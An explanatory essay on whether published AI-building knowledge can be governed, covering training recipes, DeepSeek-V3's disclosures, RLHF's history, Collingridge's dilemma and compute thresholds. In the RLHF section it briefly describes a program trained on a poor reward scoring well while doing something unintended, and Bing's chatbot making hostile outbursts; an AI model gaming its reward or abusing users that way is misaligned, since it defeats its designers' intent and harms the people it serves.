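# Governing the published knowledge of how to build AI systems

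## What is the knowledge of how to build an AI system, and what would governing it mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the science and engineering of digital systems that perform tasks commonly thought to require intelligence. Most recent progress has come from neural networks, which are programs that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The knowledge of how to build them consists of ideas, measurements, code and working habits, and researchers have published much of it in papers that anyone can read. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) define AI governance as the norms, institutions and policies that can influence the course of AI for the better. Some people who work on AI governance want to slow or steer the spread of the knowledge itself, because part of it could help someone build a dangerous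 system. Others think the attempt would be futile or expect it to do more harm than good. The disagreement rests on a claim about ideas in general, which is that anyone can copy them freely, nobody can take them back, and nobody can list their uses in advance.

### From text to a trained model

The systems at the center of the dispute are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Given "water boils at a hundred", a good model puts most of the probability on "degrees". To produce an answer, software repeatedly runs the model, picks a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text.

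Builders start with an architecture, the layout of the calculation. Nearly all current language models use some form of the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017. Its central operation, attention, lets the calculation at each token draw on the earlier tokens, with more emphasis on those that matter for the prediction. An architecture doesn't set the values of the billions of numbers used in the calculation, called weights. These start out random, so the model's output is random at first.

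Pretraining gives the weights useful values. Engineers feed the model trillions of tokens of text, and at each position it predicts the next token. If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, the training software records an error of −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The software then calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. After weeks of training on thousands of chips, the developers have a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

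Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. Then they usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, people or other programs score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores are based on human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

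Sastry and colleagues list three technical inputs to this process (compute, data and algorithms) and add human capital, the people whose expertise brings the three together. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Practitioners measure it in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights used to process each token and D is the number of tokens.

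### The recipe as distinct from the model

Developers who train an AI model end up with a file of weights and the knowledge of how they produced it. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model, and if the developer lets anyone download them, it is called an open-weight model. The knowledge is harder to identify. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organization RAND, defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may concern training (such as the transformer), post-training (such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or running a finished model at lower cost. The paper cites an estimate that such insights halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012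 and 2023.

Their definition excludes weights, raw data, and general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built that knowledge into something proprietary. Excluding public knowledge is useful for guarding secrets but less useful for a question about publication, since a method makes models cheaper to build whether or not it has been published. The transformer, one of their own examples, has been public since 2017. In the wider sense, an algorithmic insight is any technique, method or piece of design know-how, public or not, that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to build.

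A training recipe is the full set of instructions for one model: architecture, training method, data preparation, settings and engineering. It combines many insights with much routine detail. Recipes and weights are valuable in different ways. In an example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, someone who had stolen the core of RLHF before its publication would have had no model to run, but would have had a way to improve every language model they trained from then on. A model's weights are useful at once to anyone with the machines to run them, whereas a recipe is useful only to those who can carry it out.

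### A published recipe: DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-V3 on December 26, 2024, with a detailed technical report. Newer models have surpassed the model, but the report is still a good example of what developers publish and what they withhold.

The report describes the model's design in detail. The model has 671 billion weights, but only 37 billion take part in processing any one token. This works because most layers of the network contain 256 small sub-networks, or "experts", and a selection step sends each token to eight of them. A known problem with this arrangement, called a mixture of experts, is that the selection step can keep choosing the same few experts, so the others learn little and their chips sit idle. Engineers used to correct this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training error, which made the predictions somewhat worse. DeepSeek's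 engineers instead gave each expert an adjustable number that counts only in the selection. After every training step, the software lowers this number for overused experts and raises it for underused ones. Those two sentences state the complete algorithmic insight. The report also describes a form of attention that needs less memory and a training objective under which the model predicts more than one token ahead.

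The training settings are there too, including the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. It climbs to 0.00022 over the first 2,000 steps, stays there until the model has processed 10 trillion tokens, and then declines. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and post-training accounted for only about 5,000 of those chip-hours. By the rule of thumb above, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ Meta stated for Llama 3.1.

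DeepSeek priced those chip-hours at two dollars each, for a total of about $5.6 million. That figure covers only the final run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek itself excluded its earlier research and its ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component to see what it contributes. They also cite analysts who put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million. The Interconnects article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* also warns against treating the price of the final run as the cost of developing such a model. The earlier experiments produced knowledge too, including knowledge of what had failed, and a report on the successful run conveys only part of it.

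The largest omission is detail about the data. DeepSeek gives the quantity and describes the collection in general terms as diverse, of high quality, and richer than before in mathematics and programming. This description does not identify the texts, their proportions, or how the engineers filtered them. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models against 24 yes-or-no criteria from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a scorecard of what AI developers disclose. DeepSeek-V3's base model met five: the size of the data, the hardware, the stages of training, the objective of each stage, and whether the model derives from an earlier one. It met none of the seven criteria on where the data came from or the three on how the developers processed it. DeepSeek also did not release training code.

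A score of five out of 24 reflects something close to secrecy about whose writing went into the model, but it is a misleading measure of what a builder can learn. None of the 24 criteria concerns the architecture or the learning rate, which DeepSeek described most openly. The criteria are also strict. Llama 3.1 received no credit for compute, although Meta had published the number of operations, because Meta had not explained how it measured them. Individual entries may contain errors, since a chatbot proposed the scores and both authors then checked each one, the second with access to the first's verdicts. The decline in DeepSeek's scores is more informative than their level. Its first three entries each met six criteria, and the next three met five, four and three, the last being DeepSeek-V4-Flash of 2026. With V3, the company began disclosing its hardware but stopped describing its data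 processing in a way that met the criteria.

Other developers have made different choices about what to publish. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 contains no details of the architecture, number of weights, hardware, training compute, data construction or training method. OpenAI did not release the weights either. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Mistral 7B, but that model met one of the 24 criteria. Projects such as OLMo and Pythia go much further, publishing data, code and intermediate versions of the model alongside the weights. *Puro-2B* (2026) calls such releases "open-recipe" to distinguish them from releases that are only open-weight. A company can therefore release a model's weights without the recipe, or in principle the recipe without the weights. In Islam and Zaman's audit, all 14 openly reproducible entries came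 with training code and with data that outsiders could in principle obtain; none of the 27 open-weight entries did. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) observes that published data and methods make it easier for a nation to train its own model.

### Why knowledge is an awkward thing to control

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is non-rivalrous if one person can use it without leaving less of it for others. Any number of cooks can follow the same bread recipe at once, for example, whereas a loaf is gone once someone eats it. A good is excludable if its owner can stop others from using it at reasonable cost, as a cinema does by checking tickets at the door.

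DeepSeek's method of balancing experts was non-rivalrous from the day its engineers thought of it. Before publication it was also at least partly excludable, because an outsider would have had to break in, hire someone away or find the idea independently. Publishing the method made it non-excludable. Sastry and colleagues describe data, algorithms and trained models as non-rivalrous goods that people share easily, in contrast to chips, which are physical objects and so easier to withhold.

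Publishing a paper makes only part of the knowledge public. Written knowledge is recorded in text, code or diagrams. Tacit knowledge is skill that practitioners have not written down and usually pass on by working together. The bread recipe gives the quantities and the oven temperature, but a baker knows by touch when the dough has been kneaded enough, and an apprentice learns this by working with the baker. Training runs require similar judgment. DeepSeek's engineers report that they never had to discard a stretch of training and return to an earlier state of the model. A newcomer would typically learn from colleagues when to do that, and how to tell a passing disturbance from a ruined run. A published recipe may therefore not be enough to reproduce a system.

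The same piece of knowledge can exist in both forms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that one recipe may sit in code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads, and that a thief could get it from any of them. Participants in their workshop thought that even an idea as consequential as the attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

### Four points at which a rule can act

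To "govern" knowledge can mean several things, depending on when the rule applies. For the balancing method in DeepSeek-V3 there were four possibilities:

1. Before the research. A funder could have refused to pay for experiments on mixtures of experts, or a government could have required a license for them.
2. Before publication. DeepSeek could have kept the method to itself, or a state could have demanded a review or imposed secrecy. The RAND study is about this stage. Its security levels run from ordinary good practice up to isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel.
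3. While the knowledge spreads. An authority could order websites to remove the report, or forbid people to teach the method to certain foreigners.
4. When someone uses it. A rule could apply to the chips, to the training run in which an engineer employs the method, or to the finished model and what people do with it.

A license for research burdens every scientist in a field, including the many whose work would never have harmed anyone, while a rule about use burdens those who act on the results. Licensing research also requires the regulator to know more in advance, because nobody can be sure what an experiment will find before it is run. By the time someone is training a large model, the regulator at least has a definite project to examine.

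Once DeepSeek had posted its report, it was too late to prevent the research on expert balancing or keep the method secret. A rule could still apply to the training data, which the company has never released, and to later methods that other researchers might build on this one. Publication closes off some controls for some parts of the knowledge, at different times for different parts. The question is which of the four points remain after publication, and how much a rule can still achieve there.

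## Why are the uses of a scientific idea hard to predict or steer?

People who doubt that anyone can govern published AI methods usually think that rules about use are all that remains after publication. Their reasoning would apply to almost any science:

1. A general idea has uses that its authors cannot list.
2. Publication gives the idea to everyone, and nobody can take it back.
3. Later users combine it with other ideas, some of which do not exist yet when the authors publish.
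4. A rule aimed at the idea itself therefore either blocks good uses along with bad ones or comes too late.

A rule applied before an idea is published has to treat all its uses alike, because nobody knows yet which ones will matter. After publication, the harmful use may be obvious, but by then too many people know the idea for a prohibition to achieve much.

### Uses that the experts missed

The best-known story supporting the argument comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist and philosopher who opposed plans to direct British science toward public benefit. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he recalled appearing on a BBC radio program with the philosopher Bertrand Russell in January 1945. Someone asked them what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, although the theory was forty years old and Russell had written a popular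 book about it. That August, American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The bombs released energy by splitting atomic nuclei, and that energy equaled the mass the nuclei lost times the speed of light squared, as given by Einstein's equation E = mc².

The story is weaker evidence than it first appears. In January 1945 many physicists could have answered the question at once, but they were working on a secret project. One of them, Leo Szilard, had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Polanyi and Russell were well-informed outsiders, and they had no answer partly because of wartime secrecy and partly because foresight is limited. Polanyi allowed that they should perhaps have done better.

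Polanyi wrote that when Einstein began work on relativity, another dozen or more major discoveries had to come before anyone could use the theory to make a bomb. Einstein's equation E = mc² gives the energy released when a gram of matter disappears, but it contains no method for making that happen. Physicists first had to discover the neutron (1932), then fission (1938), and then that a splitting nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Einstein could not have listed the bomb among the uses of his theory in 1905, because most of the ideas a bomb required did not yet exist.

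The English mathematician G. H. Hardy made a prediction that failed even faster. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) he wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that nobody was likely to for many years. Relativity had a military use within five years. Number theory, the study of whole numbers, became the basis of public-key encryption in the 1970s, and armies now use such encryption to protect their messages. The best-known system works because a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

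Hardy drew a moral conclusion from his prediction. Skovsmose explains in *Hardy's deep sigh* that Hardy considered "real" mathematics innocent because it had no useful applications. If that had been true, a mathematician could have published anything with a clear conscience. The premise proved false, which removes that excuse, but it doesn't follow that Hardy should have withheld his theorems, because he had no way of knowing which of them would matter, or to whom.

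### What Popper's argument rules out

Polanyi and Hardy give examples, but the philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove the general point. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked theories, such as Marxism, that claim to foretell the course of history. He argued that the growth of knowledge influences history and that nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge by rational methods, so nobody can predict the course of history. The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reason why the growth of knowledge can't be predicted: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." An article on the website Mises Wire explains the contradiction Popper had in mind. Anyone who could predict tomorrow's knowledge would already have it today, so it would not be knowledge we gain only tomorrow.

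Popper's argument is convincing about the content of a discovery. Nobody could have described the transformer in detail in 2010 without inventing it. But people can often predict that someone will make a certain kind of discovery. For years, new techniques have reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so there is reason to expect further reductions, even though nobody can say which technique will produce them. People can also predict what a thing would do if someone made it. A toxicologist may recognize a molecule as a likely poison years before any chemist works out how to synthesize it. Regulators mostly need these two kinds of forecast, and Popper's argument doesn't rule out either.

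### Why publication invites unforeseen combinations

In academic science, authors lose most of their control over an idea when they publish it. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation based partly on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, describes the rules of AI conferences, where researchers publish most of their papers. Under these rules, the ideas in a paper "belong to the literature" once it appears. The authors can demand a citation but have no right to stop anyone from using the ideas. They could apply for a patent on a technique, as industrial laboratories sometimes do, but this is not widespread.

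Shevlane points out that AI researchers build the things they study, and that they customarily upload the code, and often the trained model, along with their papers so that others can check the results. Other people can then adapt the software to a new purpose without repeating the research. Still, many readers of a paper lack the skill or the computers to act on it.

Polanyi explained why strangers are so productive when they build on each other's work. He imagined a group of helpers with a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each works alone on a share of the pieces, few of the pieces will fit together. If each gets a copy of the whole puzzle, the group will do little better than its best member. The helpers make rapid progress only when they work in sight of one another, because each can then see what the others have placed and what to try next. Published results let scientists see each other's work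 in the same way. Polanyi thought that a supervisor who told each helper which piece to look for would slow the whole group to the speed of one person.

If he is right, unforeseen uses are the purpose of publication, and a restriction that prevented them would also prevent much of the progress that people value science for. This argument is about what a restriction would sacrifice, and it gives no reason to think that one would fail to work.

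### The transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, and it was mainly about machine translation. Most translation systems of the time read a sentence one word after another, which made it hard to divide the work among many chips. Attention lets the chips process all the words of a sentence at once during training. The paper reported better scores than earlier systems on translation from English into German and French. Its larger model trained for three and a half days on eight chips.

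Little in those results pointed to a program that could hold a conversation or write software. The researchers expected their method to have many uses beyond translation, but they did not foresee the one that made it famous. They also tested it on the grammatical analysis of sentences, and at the end of the paper they announced plans to apply it to images, audio and video.

Other people supplied what was missing. At OpenAI, Alec Radford led work on pretraining a transformer on a large body of text and then adapting it to particular tasks. OpenAI and others made such models far larger. OpenAI has since written that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear as the models' predictions improved. Developers then used human feedback to make the models follow instructions. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than five years after the paper on translation.

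A specialist reading the paper in 2017 might have guessed that the next step was to train transformers on the next token. Paul Christiano, who was a researcher at OpenAI during those years and the main author of the human-feedback method discussed below, calls this a natural thing to do with transformers in the discussion published with *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. But he wrote that in 2023, when everyone knew that the step had worked.

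If a government office had reviewed "Attention Is All You Need" before its publication in 2017, it would have found a faster way to translate. To prevent the chatbots of 2022, the office would have had to suppress a translation method based on a guess. That would have been too broad, because it would also have delayed other work that came to use attention, such as the prediction of protein structures. By the time the chatbots had shown what the method could do, a rule would have been too late, because students were learning the method from textbooks and programmers could download it in standard software.

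### Learning from human preferences

The method behind RLHF, by contrast, came from work intended as a contribution to safety. Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) in the same month as the transformer paper. Reinforcement learning depends on a score, called the reward. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the reward, and a program trained on a poor formula may learn to score well while doing something its designers never wanted. The researchers instead let people show what they wanted by choosing between examples of the program's behavior.

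A program controlled a simulated robot or played a video game. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked closer to the goal. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It assigned a reward to each moment of a clip. If the rewards in clip A add up to R(A) and those in clip B to R(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

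e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

When the totals are equal, the probability that a person chooses A is one half. When A's total is higher by 1, it is about 73 percent. Training adjusted the reward model until it gave high probability to the choices people had made, and the program then practiced to increase the predicted reward. With about 900 comparisons, people taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers had no reward formula.

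In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recounts that he meant from the start to apply the method to language models. Radford helped him build a prototype in mid-2017, but it used an older architecture because the transformer had not come out yet, and the results did not look good enough to pursue on a larger scale. A team led by Geoffrey Irving finished a first project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, and by the time he left in early 2021, some of his colleagues had begun to put the method into products. The idea did have to wait for a better architecture and larger models, consistent with the argument, but its technical use did not surprise Christiano, because he had planned it.

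The dispute is over the commercial result. In the discussion beneath the post, a critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020 to much less public excitement. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to something like $10 billion of additional investment in making AI more capable, and attributed most of that to RLHF. He said that earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers with offensive remarks, and that RLHF let a company suppress such behavior and sell the product.

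Christiano thought that RLHF deserved much less of the credit or blame for ChatGPT, because companies could have built nearly as good a product by training a model to imitate good dialogues. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and trained for conversation, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He also thought that others would have developed RLHF once it was worth money. His wild guess was that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

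Neither side had decisive evidence. One comparison was between two OpenAI models from 2022. The company trained the older one on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and the newer one with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano reported only modest differences between them, but other participants noted that the newer model might also have had better data. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which came out in early 2023 and soon became known for hostile outbursts, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and another reply attributed the outbursts to poor training in general.

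The two resolved part of their disagreement by comparing definitions. The critic had been counting some $200 to $500 billion a year as AI investment. Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised a total of that size by 2 to 5 percent. He estimated that without its release powerful AI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both figures are guesses by people with a stake in the answer, but even the critic's is a few months at most.

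*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* addresses another objection, that Christiano's work either made no difference, because other people would have developed RLHF anyway, or sped up dangerous technology, because they would not have. He answered that most research in science and engineering matters because it makes things happen sooner or differently, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. One benefit he counted was having a working basic method. Without one, he thought, the more difficult safety problems would be hard to study because researchers could not observe where the basic method fails. He also warned that holding back useful methods might only delay progress and make it faster and more abrupt once people discovered what the models could do.

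RLHF is harder to govern than the transformer because its good use and its feared use are nearly the same. A model that does what people ask is safer in many ordinary respects and, for the same reason, easier to sell. A rule that permitted safety research and restricted capabilities research would have allowed the 2017 RLHF paper. Christiano himself considers it "unrealistic and deeply unstable" to rely on nobody thinking of the method.

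### Collingridge's dilemma

The claim that rules come too early or too late is older than modern AI. The British scholar David Collingridge gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology can be controlled in its early stages, but too little is then known about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, whose design would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee smog or the effects of leaded gasoline. Later everyone could see the harm, but by that stage a technology is part of the "economics and social fabric", a phrase quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018).

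Collingridge was writing about technologies such as cars, which became hard to change gradually, as roads, suburbs and industries grew up around them. An idea becomes hard to withdraw almost at once, when its authors post the paper and other people copy it. The period when control is easy may therefore end before anyone has used the idea. The devices that people later build with it still go through the slow process he described, and governments have often caught up with those. A government that is too late to recall an idea may therefore still be able to regulate what people do with it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and rejects the view that control is impossible. Countries cleaned up their cars even though millions of dirty ones were already on the road when they began.

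The same article finds that regulators did well when the way a technology caused harm was already familiar, even if the technology was new. A new factory process, for example, may emit a pollutant that chemists know well. Regulators did worse when the harm depended on how people chose to use a versatile tool, or when a single name covered many different activities. The article gives "artificial intelligence" as an example of such a name. Rules for such a vague category tend to restrict harmless work and miss harmful work, and researchers easily got around clumsy laws against cloning and stem-cell research. The general ideas of AI present both difficulties, because they are versatile and nobody can say exactly where the category ends.

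Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that Collingridge's dilemma leaves out most real cases. It assumes that we either know too little about a technology's effects or learn about them too late to control them, but prediction comes in degrees. Nobody in 1908 could foresee what the car would do to cities, but someone assessing the electric car in 1990 could draw on eighty years of experience with cars. A new way of training language models is closer to the electric car, because its inventors cannot list every use but have seen the effects of earlier improvements.

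Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars keep citing his dilemma but neglect his remedies, above all his advice to prefer decisions that can be corrected and to keep options open. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and can undo its effects at little expense. Publishing a method does badly by this standard, because a laboratory can publish a withheld paper later but cannot reverse publication. Taken alone, this favors delay when a result might be dangerous. But Croy shows that keeping options open also has drawbacks, and that people who cannot predict the harm cannot tell how much delay is justified.

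### Harmful uses that scientists foresaw

A single terrible use may be enough to justify a restriction, even if a regulator can't list all the others, and scientists sometimes foresee such a use. In December 2024, Adamala and 37 colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognize their targets the same way. The scientists feared that a mirror bacterium might evade both and spread through people, animals and plants.

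The researchers who warned about mirror bacteria thought nobody could build one for at least a decade. Some of them had been interested in building one themselves. They nevertheless recommended that researchers not try, and that funders not pay for the attempt, unless strong new evidence showed the danger was not real. They did not ask for an end to work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. Their warning may still be mistaken, since nobody has a mirror bacterium to test.

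The scientists could give this warning because they had a particular object in mind and knew how it could do harm. They could restrict attempts to build the object and leave the underlying chemistry free. The attention mechanism offers nothing similar. It is a component, like the neutron in the physics of the 1930s, and anyone writing a rule would have to name the machine that people might build with it.

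*Social Control of Technological Risks* lists three cases before mirror life in which experts feared that research itself could cause a catastrophe: the first experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, work that made deadly influenza viruses easier to transmit, and particle colliders. Specialists debated the danger in each case, and research paused during the debate in the two biological ones. Control was comparatively easy because public agencies paid for much of the work and the scientists knew one another. It is less certain whether the risk assessments were any good. No catastrophe followed from the DNA experiments or the colliders, but the article acknowledges that this might have been luck.

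### Predicting, steering and stopping

The claim that nobody can control where science leads may mean that nobody can predict the uses of an idea, that nobody can steer them, or that nobody can stop them. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others. Polanyi thought that science moved by unpredictable steps and that no authority could direct it toward useful ends, but he had no doubt that an authority could halt it. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. His example was Soviet genetics, which the state had suppressed for twenty-five years.

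Polanyi's case against steering is weaker than his case against prediction. He relied on episodes such as an attempt in 1945 to get the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, to list neglected subjects that universities ought to support. Polanyi helped write the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The chemists recommended that the country establish a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody ever raised this with him at Manchester, where he was professor of physical chemistry. The episode shows that a committee with no money to distribute had no influence. He also explicitly excluded research in industrial and government laboratories from his argument, and companies now do much of the leading work in AI. A company that pays its researchers to make training cheaper is steering them, even though it cannot know what they will find. Christiano also steered, on a small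 scale, when he worked on human feedback because he expected safety research to need it.

Stopping research does not require predicting its results, since a government can close a laboratory without knowing what its scientists would have discovered. People may also foresee a use clearly and still be unable to prevent it. For example, Christiano's view of RLHF is roughly that someone was going to train language models on human preferences once companies had good ones to sell.

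The four-step argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. It gives good reason to expect that a finely adjusted rule, written in advance for a general idea, will not work as intended. It gives much less reason to think that a blunt prohibition would fail, at least before the idea is widely known. The objection to a prohibition is that it also blocks useful applications. A prohibition on mirror bacteria seems likely to block few of them, because chemists can go on making mirror molecules. A prohibition on the transformer would have blocked better translation and many other uses that nobody in 2017 could count.

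## How does governing ideas differ from governing chips, data and trained models?

A government that cannot sensibly forbid an idea may still control the chips and data people need to use it, or the model weights that result. Ideas, chips, data and weights differ in how easily a regulator can control them.

| | Ideas | Data | Chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an authority detect who has them? | Hardly ever | Sometimes, if the collection is large or has a known owner | Yes for large clusters, with difficulty for single chips | Hardly ever, once copies circulate |
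| Can an owner keep others out? | Only before publication | Yes for private collections, hardly for public web text | Yes | Yes before release, no afterwards |
| Can anyone measure them? | Only roughly, by the compute they save | Quantity yes, quality poorly | Yes, in chips or FLOP | Size yes, abilities only through imperfect tests |
| How many suppliers are there? | Anyone who does research | Many for web text, few for specialized material | Very few at several stages of production | Few for the most capable models, many for weaker ones |
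| Can anyone recall them after release? | No | No, though an owner can refuse new copies | In principle, by seizing them | No |

Weights can be copied as easily as ideas, but before release they are one digital object in a known place. At one byte per weight, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3 fill about 671 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive, but it is enough data for a company to notice when someone moves it out of the network. An employee can memorize the model's method for balancing work among its experts and leave without transferring any data.

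A developer can also let people use a model without giving them the weights, by running it on its own servers and answering requests over the internet. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that the developer can then keep safeguards in place and charge for use. Once the developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses the ability to do either.

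Data is easier to govern than ideas but harder to govern than chips. Anyone can collect text from the public web, but a company that pays specialists to write exercises for its models can keep the results to itself. Because such a collection is expensive to make, a regulator can have some control over it, but it is easy to copy, so that control lasts only until it leaks.

### The case for chips

Tim Hwang drew attention to the role of hardware in AI policy in 2018, and in February 2024 Sastry and colleagues made the first full case for governing compute. They base it on four properties. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical goods, so a seller can refuse to supply them. Their computing power is easy to measure and verify. A handful of companies dominate several stages of production;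 for example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

A government could use these properties to monitor AI development, for example by requiring cloud providers to report large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. It could direct compute toward projects it considers beneficial. It could also enforce prohibitions by requiring chips to be built so that they cannot connect to more than a set number of others, or by using a system that requires several parties to consent before a risky training run begins. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable. They warn that careless versions could invade privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power, and they would exempt small-scale computing.

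The measure lawmakers have adopted is the compute threshold, a rule that applies to models trained with more than a stated amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one at 10^26. According to Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, thresholds appeal because the amount of compute is a rough guide to what a model will be able to do, so officials can decide before a model is finished whether it needs testing. Few companies have to comply, because few can afford such large training runs.

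Sastry and colleagues listed algorithmic progress among the limits of their approach. Much of the research since 2025 concerns how serious that limit is, and the estimates differ greatly.

### How better methods undercut a threshold

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If it improves by a factor g each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C/g^t operations after t years. Suppose that some capability now takes 10^26 FLOP. Three years later it takes

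10^26 / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP if g = 3, and

10^26 / 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP if g = 6.

The figure for g = 3 is close to the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. At that run's cost per operation, the price of the capability would fall from about $170 million to about $6 million. With g = 6, it would fall below $1 million, even if chips got no cheaper. The model would be as capable as before, but its training compute would now be far below a threshold of 10^26 operations.

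A regulator could lower the threshold every year, and Sastry and colleagues recommend revisiting such rules periodically. Kembery objects that nobody has worked out what evidence or procedure this would require. Each reduction also brings more developers under the rule, which erodes the advantage of having few to supervise. Whether the threshold needs to fall depends on its purpose. One meant to single out the most capable models in the world can stay where it is or even rise, but one meant to keep a particular dangerous ability rare has to fall as fast as efficiency improves.

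The formula assumes that every developer benefits from every improvement. This is roughly true of published methods, but an unpublished method at first helps only its owner. OpenAI described GPT-2 openly in 2019, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 was uninformative. Pilz and colleagues thought that improvements had come to spread mainly through employees who changed jobs. An outsider's g therefore depends partly on what the leading laboratories choose to publish.

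### How fast does efficiency improve?

The halving every eight months cited in the RAND study covers only pretraining and is a factor of about 2.8 a year, which people usually round to three. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimate a factor of about six a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability score for each model. They then related the score C to the training compute F:

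C = k log F + b

Here k is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta had trained models of several sizes by the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. After a year's rise, a developer can reach the same C with log F lower by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the developer needs only about a sixth of the compute.

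The weak point is k, which rests on only twelve models. Llama 2 alone implies a factor of about 4, and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20. Across the three generations, the range is 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues get a factor of 9, with a range of 3 to 40, when they look instead at the models with the best algorithms at each date.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The author, Aaron Scher, asked how quickly the compute required for a capability falls after it is first reached, which he calls catch-up progress. This is closer to a regulator's worry than the speed of progress at the frontier is. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 into levels by their score on an index of ten benchmarks.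 At each level, he fitted a line through the models that had used less training compute than any earlier model to reach it. The required compute fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of nearly 60 on a weighted average of the lines.

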